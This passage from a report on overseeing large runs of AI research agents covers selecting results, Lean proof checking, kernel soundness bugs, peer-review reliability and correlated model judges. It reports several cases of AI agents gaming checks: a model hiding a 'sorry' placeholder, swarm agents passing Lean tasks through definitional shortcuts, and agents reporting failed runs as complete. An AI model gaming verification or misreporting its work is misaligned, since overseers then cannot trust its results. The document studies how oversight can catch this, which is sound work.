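Choosing the final entry by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well, so most of this gain apparently did not come from the last 10% of the data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the self-reporting agents had suffered mainly from noise, such as lucky splits of the data and bugs in the scoring code, rather than from memorising the test. One bug produced perfect scores whatever the data and ruined the rest of that search. The researchers add that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute. Their runs used eight agents,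 and an overseer who picks from thousands of candidates is much more likely to choose one that scored well by luck.

### How well people pick

Many research results have no automatic score, so somebody has to judge them. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, tested how well people judge their own group's ideas. They asked 44 students, in groups of four, to invent products for other students. Every student tried two formats, one with 30 minutes of group work and the other with 10 minutes alone followed by 20 as a group. Each group then agreed on its five best ideas, and separate panels rated all 443 ideas for business value and for how likely customers were to buy the product.

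Groups whose members started alone produced about 28 ideas, compared with 12 for groups that worked together throughout, and their five best ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 for business value, compared with 5.2. But they lost this advantage at selection because they didn't recognise their best ideas. The five they chose averaged 4.6, compared with 4.8 for the other groups. Their lead on customers' interest in buying shrank from 0.9 points for the five best ideas to 0.3 for the five they chose.

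The correlation between a group's ranking and the panels' was below 0.2 in both formats. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected quality of the winner is the best-of-N figure multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. That correlation was 0.71 in the example with 1,000 candidates. With a correlation of 0.18, the winner among 1,000 ideas would be about 0.6 standard deviations above average, about as good as the better of two ideas drawn at random.

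Students ranked their own ideas better before any discussion than their groups did afterwards. An overseer can copy this by having fresh agents rate candidates before they see each other's ratings. This result is also a reason not to let a group of agents nominate its own best work, although agents may be better or worse than students at judging what they produce.

Outside experts have a different problem, since their scores can depend on how close a proposal is to their own field. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) turned the first round of a medical school's grant competition into an experiment. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who were not told who had written them. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points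 on a 10-point scale, which is large given that scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 after adjusting for the proposal and the evaluator. Evaluators seemed to notice more flaws in work from fields they knew well, so a proposal could lose simply because it was assigned to people who understood it well.

Evaluators also marked down highly novel proposals by about as much, though a little novelty raised a proposal's score. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average, since nobody knew their true quality. Kornish and Ulrich found no sign that unusual product ideas were better. But an overseer who wants one excellent result cares more about how good the best novel proposals are than about their average quality. It therefore makes sense to reserve a small part of the testing budget, perhaps a tenth, for candidates that score well among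 the most novel ones. Adding more evaluators won't correct a bias against novelty, because averaging their scores removes random disagreement but not a bias they share.

People also choose differently when they have too much to read. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) followed 922 organisations that received 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. The organisations gave less attention to suggestions unlike what they already knew, and the gap widened as the number of suggestions grew. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares this to answering the easiest emails first after a week's holiday. He advises organisations to aim for 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone. The study measured attention, so it can't show how many of the neglected suggestions were good.

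Agents can read 10,000 suggestions without tiring, so an overseer can have them read everything and give people a short list. This helps only if the agents don't prefer familiar ideas themselves. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that the 6,749 scientists who rated hypotheses from AI models preferred probable, familiar ones to novel ones. Model judges gave nearly everything a fairly good rating and strongly favoured AI-written hypotheses on novelty. A small model that the researchers trained on the scientists' preferences did up to 27% better than the best general models, and matched the scientists' ratings more closely than the scientists matched each other. It is therefore a promising way to sort a long list, but it has probably also learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

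### Ranking ideas by tournament

If a judge rates almost every idea 7 out of 10, the ratings can't separate the best from the rest. Asking the judge which of two ideas is better avoids this problem. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that ranks research hypotheses this way. Some of its agents propose hypotheses and others review them. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in a tournament, using simulated scientific debates. The system gives the other agents a summary of why hypotheses won or lost, which they use to improve their proposals. Scientists receive an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses.

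A simple knockout would be a poor way to run such a tournament. Among 1,024 ideas, the winner has to survive ten rounds, and an idea that wins each match with probability 80% survives all ten only 11% of the time. Ratings are safer because one defeat doesn't eliminate an idea. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, an idea with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

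An idea rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of the time. After each match, the winner gains points in proportion to how surprising the win was, and the loser drops by the same number. If a match can transfer at most 32 points, then with this 200-point gap the favourite gains about 8 by winning and the underdog gains about 24. For 1,000 ideas, an overseer can run twenty rounds that pair ideas with similar ratings, which takes 10,000 matches instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair.

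More matches reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct the judge's bias. If the judge consistently prefers ideas that sound plausible, the ratings will precisely measure how plausible ideas sound. Feedback can make this worse, because agents start writing what wins. ScienMag's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024) describes a similar effect in people, found in a study of 1.44 million suggestions to organisations that made their choices public. Organisations with more consistent choices tended to favour similar ideas, and over time contributors adjusted their proposals to match.

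A tournament also produces a winner even if every idea in it is bad. The overseer can guard against this by entering a few ideas of known quality, such as published hypotheses that experiments have since confirmed or refuted. If refuted ideas finish near the top, the ranking is a poor guide to quality.

Laboratory experiments supported some of the co-scientist's proposals. Drugs that it suggested for a type of leukaemia inhibited tumour cells, and in two days it proposed a mechanism of gene transfer between bacteria that a research group had already discovered but not published. These results show that the system can produce good hypotheses, but they are little evidence that its tournament ranks them well. Scientists chose what to test from the system's suggestions, so nobody knows whether lower-ranked hypotheses would have done as well. The most direct way to find out would be to test a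 few of those at random.

### How much survives

In early 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published unusually complete figures on selection in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave an agent 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. A model checked the output and narrowed it to 212 candidate solutions, and human experts reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

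| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidates after checks by a model | 212 |
| Candidates with a definite verdict from experts | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 |

Experts therefore graded about 15 candidates for each meaningful solution. Only 13 of the 63 solutions were meaningful. Most of the other 50 answered a trivial reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended. Even a stricter check of the reasoning would have passed them, so an overseer needs to check separately whether a result answers the intended question. Some of the 13 also matched solutions already in the literature.

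The table doesn't show how many good solutions the model rejected among the first 488. An overseer could estimate this by having experts read 50 of the rejects, chosen at random. If they found one good solution, the filter probably discarded about ten in total, nearly as many as the 13 it let through. Models have improved a lot since this study, so current agents would probably have higher yields.

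### Pooling estimates without hiding the disagreement

When agents estimate the same quantity, the overseer shouldn't pick one agent's result. If 100 agents analyse separate datasets in which a drug has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 99% chance that at least one reports an effect. Agents analysing the same data will share many errors, which lowers that figure, but an overseer who picks the most striking result is still likely to publish a false one.

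People who analyse the same data disagree more than most readers of scientific papers would expect. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but defensible choices, such as which other facts about a player to take into account.

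Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found the same problem in brain imaging in 2020. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams used brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions to test the same nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams used the same procedure, and on average a fifth of them disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis. Yet most of their maps of brain activity looked alike before they applied significance cut-offs, so much of the disagreement appeared only when they turned similar numbers into a yes or a no. Agents should therefore submit their estimates and margins of error, and wait to give a yes or a no until the overseer has seen them all.

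The simplest way to pool estimates is to average them, but an average of many analyses can look far more certain than it is. Let s be the standard deviation of the error that comes from the data, which every agent shares, and let a be the standard deviation that comes from agents' different choices. If m agents choose independently, the variance of their average is

s² + a²/m

With s and a both equal to 1, one analysis has an error of about 1.4, and the average of 100 has an error of about 1.0. Adding more agents then hardly helps, because they all use the same data. An overseer who treated the 100 estimates as separate studies would calculate an error of 0.1, ten times too small. Errors from the agents' shared training add to s and are harder to detect.

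Averaging can also hide the agents' most useful finding. Suppose half of them estimate that a treatment extends life by 10 months and the other half estimate no effect, because the two halves account differently for patients who left the trial. No analysis supports the average of 5 months. If the overseer keeps the separate estimates and a record of each agent's choices, they can easily see that the conclusion depends on one decision. Someone can then work out which way of accounting for those patients is right, or collect the missing data.

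Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variation in these studies. Some agents will likewise have misread the question or made a plain mistake, and the overseer should remove their estimates. It is safer to judge the methods before looking at the answers, because it is tempting to find fault with whichever analysis gives an inconvenient result. The overseer can then report the median, the range and the choices that changed the estimate most.

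Silberzahn and Uhlmann had to recruit 29 teams for this kind of study, but an overseer can have agents run 100 analyses overnight. Copies of the same model may all skip the same defensible choice, so the overseer should deliberately assign some of these choices.

### Merging partial results

The team that won the Netflix Prize had formed from three earlier teams and blended the predictions of hundreds of models. Blending worked well because every model predicted the same thing, a film's rating, so the team could combine the numbers into a single prediction. Most partial results are harder to combine. For example, two changes may each make a program faster but conflict when used together.

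Ten changes to a program can be combined in 1,024 ways, usually too many to test. An overseer can add the changes one at a time, starting with the most valuable, and keep each one only if the whole program improves. This takes ten tests, and removing each surviving change in turn to see which ones no longer help takes at most ten more. Any of these tests may keep a change that improved the score only by chance, so the finished program still needs to be scored on data that none of them used.

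Hambardzumyan and colleagues have some evidence that building on good results works better than just picking the best one. In their full system, agents usually improved an earlier candidate that had scored well, and about 15% of the time they combined two. In another version, agents always started from scratch and the system picked the best result. After 72 hours, the full system beat 76% of human entrants and the other version beat 65%, with the same number of agents and processors. Since agents combined candidates only about 15% of the time, most of the gain probably came from improving one candidate at a time.

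Written results need more care, because no test fails when two paragraphs contradict each other. A model that merges twenty drafts into one may produce smooth text that omits their disagreements. The overseer should ask it to list every contradiction it finds and to keep each claim linked to its provenance record. If two drafts give different values for the same constant, the merged draft should show both until someone finds out why they differ.

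## Checking what a machine can decide

An overseer who has picked the most promising results still doesn't know which of their claims are true. A program can settle some of those claims, even when a thousand agents are producing them. But it settles only the exact question somebody gives it, which may differ from the claim in an agent's paper.

### Proofs, certificates and reruns

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. Hales wanted such a check because twelve referees had spent about four years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, and said they were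 only 99% certain of it. He and his colleagues needed more than a decade to finish a formal version, in 2014, whereas GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Bugs in the rest of Lean shouldn't matter much, since the kernel will reject any faulty steps they produce. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts review. If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof guarantees that the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms the proof uses, but not that it is the theorem someone meant to prove.

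A certificate is data that makes a claim easy to check, however hard the data was to find. Two factors certify that a large number isn't prime, and anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. In the Equational Theories Project, the table of a small magma certified that one law doesn't imply another. An exported Lean proof is also a certificate, because any kernel can replay its steps, however the proof was found.

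If somebody reruns an agent's code and gets the same number, the agent didn't invent the number or copy it wrongly, but the code may still calculate the wrong thing.

### Four questions about the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was an extreme case for machine checking, with 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to judge such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He listed four questions:

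1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had satisfactory answers to all four questions by the next day, and declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that they had full confidence in the proof.

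Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. He writes what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean: for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. The two lines still compile because Lean lets people write false statements, though it won't accept a proof of one.

The Riemann statement was much safer because Mathlib already contained it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 16 months before anybody had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make a proof easier. In ordinary notation it is:

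If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute. The comparison also depends on Mathlib's definition of the function ζ, which experts had vetted. The "generalised" hypothesis in the same release needs slightly more care because it covers only Dirichlet L-functions, while mathematicians sometimes use the name for larger families of functions.

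Compiling this much code takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He wouldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the full proof compiled without errors on the day of its release. Dozens of other people soon compiled it too.

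Even code that compiles may prove something other than the theorem it appears to prove. An author could redefine a term somewhere in 17 million lines so that "Riemann hypothesis" means something easier to prove. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that contained the statement, imported only Mathlib and left the proof blank. Comparator, a sandboxed checker that Lean's developers launched in June 2026, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in that file. A second program, written separately, gave the same result. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies and had Lean list every axiom behind the main theorems, which used only Lean's three standard ones.

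### Why several kernels checked it

The remaining worry was a bug in the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open question about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda, a second checker, performed that check but missed a different one. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. Checkers can therefore have correlated errors, just as agents can.

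Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and the proof files they need take up a lot of memory. The Collatz episode supports his view less than it seems to. According to de Moura, the false proof passed a week-old copy of nanoda, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof.

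Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so its method can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A fault in the compiler could also spoil a run, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, in a version called con-ron.

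These precautions mostly guard against a danger that hasn't appeared yet. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, and an overseer with 10,000 agents gives them many chances to exploit one.

On the day of release, nanoda accepted the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. That is about 37 and 3.5 thread-hours, very little compared with the months of work behind the proof. Lean4lean also accepted all 175,187 files, although Sutherland had to raise its time limit for five of them. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. An overseer should record "ran out of time" and "could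 not process" separately from "rejected", or a sound proof may look like a failed one.

The later, shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. The shorter version also helps check the original, because any trick hidden in the original would have had to survive the rewrite.

### Results that pass the check and still fail

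Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof in unfinished work. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a small DeepSeek model on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. They counted a problem as solved if the code compiled and didn't contain the word "sorry". They then had Lean list the axioms behind every compiled proof and found that some still relied on the placeholder. The model had used a command that could insert it without the word appearing in the code.

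| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

In the largest search, 19 of the 44 proofs were worthless. Going from 32 separate attempts to 128 raised the apparent score by five problems but the real score by only one. If a check has a loophole, a bigger run is likely to produce more proofs that exploit it. Two other models never produced such proofs, and all three are small and fairly old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Listing the axioms takes very little time with any model.

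A list of the axioms a proof uses won't expose a shortcut in a definition. Suppose an agent has to prove that a program always stops, and it defines "stops" as "stops or runs forever". The proof is then one line long and uses no suspicious axioms. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents in one research swarm got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, a figure they take from *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri and colleagues. An overseer can prevent this by writing the definitions and statements in a file that agents can't change, and using Comparator to check each proof against it.

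A formal statement can also be accurate but narrower than the theorem it represents. On 24 November OpenAI published a preprint on the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power ω for which a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices in roughly n^ω steps. Its theorem puts ω at exactly 9/4. As Torres points out, the theorem covers circuits that use division, but the Lean version covers only those that don't. The difference matters because proving that ω is no smaller than 9/4 requires ruling out every faster method, including methods that divide. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such calculations without adding many steps, at least over infinite fields, so the gap may be easy to close, but Lean hasn't checked that step.

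OpenAI's October release has wider gaps. It includes Lean code for 290 theorems, but Buzzard reports in Xena that about 38 of the Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper will probably assume that the main result was checked.

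Sometimes the statement is true but empty. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formalisation in kinetic theory, the study of large numbers of moving particles, that imposed a condition on every function in a certain class. The class contained only the zero function, so the condition was trivial. Lean had accepted the code, but a human reviewer noticed the problem.

Finally, Lean may confirm a theorem without confirming the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement and asked for a Lean version of it. The argument factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a correct proof with the right factors.

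Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one written lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. The theorem stands, but anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate lemma from the 166-page paper can't assume Lean has checked it.

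### Getting the statement right

The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state on top of Mathlib, but other theorems need far more. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of it, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines. When he wrote, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. That makes sense for a classification, because a mistake in the list would usually make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a proof doesn't help detect mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

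An overseer can test a long statement without reading every line. Agents can try to prove that each definition includes a known example and excludes a known non-example. They can also look for one object that satisfies all of the theorem's conditions, which would have exposed the empty class in the kinetic theory work. Finally, they can try to disprove the statement. If they succeed, as they would with Buzzard's version of Fermat, the overseer can skip the search for a proof.

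Models can also compare a paper with its formal version. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguous language is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can always solve. This doesn't rule out success on particular texts. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the missing derivative in less than four minutes, though it might do worse on a whole paper, since they had told it which lemma to examine. A reasonable precaution would be to have one agent write the formal statement and a fresh one, which hasn't seen the paper, translate it back into English.

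### Checks outside mathematics

Most research can't be checked by a proof kernel, but a program can often rerun the code. Among human scientists, reruns have often failed for lack of materials. In a 2018 study, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in the journal Science, received them for 44% and reproduced the results of 26%. An overseer can avoid most of this problem by refusing any result that arrives without its files. Agents can also do more of the rerunning now. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results, and Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025.

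*Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.) The overseer should rerun the code with the original seed to confirm the reported number, then with several new seeds to see how much it varies. If a method beats another by half a percentage point but results differ by two points between seeds, the improvement may be luck even if the first rerun matches the reported number exactly.

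Rerunning code repeats any mistakes in it. Torres cites an example from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey. A model's description gave a normal distribution as N(0, 2), where 2 was the variance, but the software treated 2 as the standard deviation. The intended standard deviation was √2, or about 1.4, so the program used a distribution about 40% too wide. To catch such an error, somebody has to compare the code with the description, or write new code from the description alone.

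The overseer should also compare every number in a paper with the output file it came from. The provenance ledger in the 936-agent study made this possible. A program can check millions of numbers this way. It catches typing errors, invented figures and results left over from an earlier version, but not cases where the agent chose the wrong file. The overseer shouldn't rely on the agent's own report instead. In a benchmark of scientific workflows that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, three quarters of the failed runs in Claude Code ended with the agent reporting that the work was complete. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but checking the files is still easy.

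The natural way to check predictions by machine is to score them on a hidden test set, like those that help an overseer pick a winner. With 1,000 independent cases and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. Such a test can confirm that a method works roughly as well as reported, but not that it has improved by half a point. The result also applies only to data like the test data, so a program that reads scans well at one hospital may do badly at another.

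### When the test is an experiment

Laboratory work leaves more that a machine can't check. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, and *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that critics later questioned how it had identified them. A program can reanalyze the raw measurements and test whether another compound fits them equally well, but it can't establish that the sample was pure or that the instrument was working properly.

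The same survey found nine systems that ran a full cycle of research without a person. Seven only reran something mechanically, and an eighth had no outside check on its reported success. The ninth had an outside check, but it predates agents built on language models.

Even a well-run experiment gives only a probability that a lead is real. Suppose 10% of the leads from a run are real, and an experiment detects 80% of real effects but gives a false alarm for 5% of the other leads. A lead that passes is then real with a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If it also passes a second, independent experiment, the probability rises to about 97%. Machine checks can help by removing bad leads before the experiments. If they raise the share of real leads from 10% to 30%, a lead that passes one experiment has about an 87% chance of being real.

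### An order of work

Checking takes the least work if it starts with the statement, then moves to what the result depends on, then to the proof or run itself, and ends with an independent replay.

| Step | Lean proof | Computed result |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim | Compare what the code measures with the claim |
| Dependencies | List the axioms and compare library files with official copies | Check the versions of data and software, and look for test data in the training set |
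| Proof or run | Compile in a sandbox and run the official kernel | Rerun the deposited files on a clean machine |
| Independent replay | Run up-to-date versions of other kernels on the exported proof | Have a different model write new code from the description |

The statement comes first because the other checks are wasted if it is wrong, and because it is usually far shorter than the proof. Dependencies come next because checking them is quick and can rule out a lot of bad work, including the 19 placeholder proofs. An independent replay takes more effort and mostly catches rare errors, so an overseer with thousands of claims may want to reserve it for important results or those that other agents will build on.

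Each verdict should go into the provenance record with the checker's version and a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. Sutherland published hashes for the Riemann proof, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download it and confirm that they are checking the same 61.6-gigabyte export. Without a hash, an agent could tidy up its code after the check, and the overseer might not notice that the verdict applies to an earlier version.

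## Reviewing what a machine cannot settle

Rerunning an agent's program can confirm that it scored 66%, but someone has to read the work to judge whether that score supports the conclusion in the paper's abstract, whether the result has already been published, and whether it matters. In human science, peer reviewers do this job, usually two or three experts who advise an editor. In a parallel run, other agents often do it because there is too much for people to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

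### How much human reviewers catch

The medical journal BMJ has tested its reviewers by planting errors in papers. In one trial, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 reviewers. Each received three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average they found 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training hardly helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, including one at the BMJ, and finds no effect on the quality of reviews,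 although the results varied a lot between trials.

The error reviewers caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. A favourable review may therefore mean only that the reviewer missed the problem.

An editor can ask more people to review a paper, but this helps less than it seems to because some errors are harder to spot than others. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of catching each of nine errors, three reviewers would together find about six. Suppose instead that each reviewer had a 70% chance of catching three of the errors and a 10% chance of catching the other six. Each would still find 2.7 on average, but three reviewers together would find only 4.5, and ten would find 6.9.

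Reviewers also disagree about the papers they read. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts in total. Only about a third of the variation in ratings reflected differences between manuscripts on which reviewers agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, averaged 0.17. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree just under 59% of the time.

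The figure may understate agreement at some journals. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses a different version of kappa and finds that reviewers at one German journal agreed well about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. But reviewers seem to agree least on the questions an overseer most needs them to answer. *Structured peer review* reports that in a pilot at 23 journals, reviewers agreed 72% of the time about a manuscript's structure and flow, but only 53% of the time about whether the data supported the interpretation and 52% about whether the statistics were appropriate and well described.

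Judgements of importance are no more consistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. At the German journal, reviewers' recommendations were not associated with how often other researchers later cited the papers.

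Disagreement isn't always a weakness, though. If two reviewers miss different things, an editor learns more from the pair than from either one.

### How many reviewers a panel is worth

The effective number of reviewers is how many fully independent reviewers a panel with correlated errors is worth. For N reviewers it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², the average of N reviewers has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, while the average of n independent reviewers has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula for the effective number.

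Solving 9/(1 + 8ρ) = 2 gives a correlation of about 0.44, the figure mentioned earlier for nine model judges worth two votes. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. When the models had to pick the better of two answers to a question, the correlation was 0.440 and the effective number of votes was 1.99. In the main experiment, where the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, the correlation was 0.391 and the effective number was 2.18.

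In that experiment, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer to each of 1,000 questions. The majority vote of the nine models on the panel was right 72% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have all given the same wrong answer.

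Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings that most people happened not to share. But people's mistakes overlapped less. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people answering such questions was equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between their mistakes.

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.391, the limit is about 2.6, so a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

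### Adding judges or changing them

Once a panel has about five models, adding more of the same kind barely helps. Several easy ways of varying the panel don't help either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports similar tests with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Change to the panel | Effective number before | After |
|---|---|---|
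| Nine judges instead of five (Kohli) | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| Reworded instructions for all nine (Kohli) | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before each answer (Kohli) | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Only the best judge from each of seven families (Kohli) | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| Five small open models added to six leading ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 1.88 | 3.83 |

Leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so buying from several companies does not provide fully independent opinions. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, pairs of leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between two Gemini models. Among just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

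Part of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key, which make judges who answer correctly all appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and each judge independently gets 4% of the questions wrong. The judges' measured errors would then have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong answers to the key barely changed their estimate for ten weaker judges. A faulty key could matter much more for the leading models because they make so few errors.

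Adding small models raised the effective number because a leading model and a small one rarely failed on the same questions (their errors had a correlation of only 0.07), but it didn't always improve decisions. On the test where the three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time, their majority vote scored 93.3% and the mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5%. On a set of questions about safe answers, where the three were right only 71% of the time, their vote scored 68.0% and the mixed panel scored 71.3%. An overseer shouldn't choose a panel by its effective number alone, because judges who decide by tossing coins are perfectly independent but no more accurate than chance.

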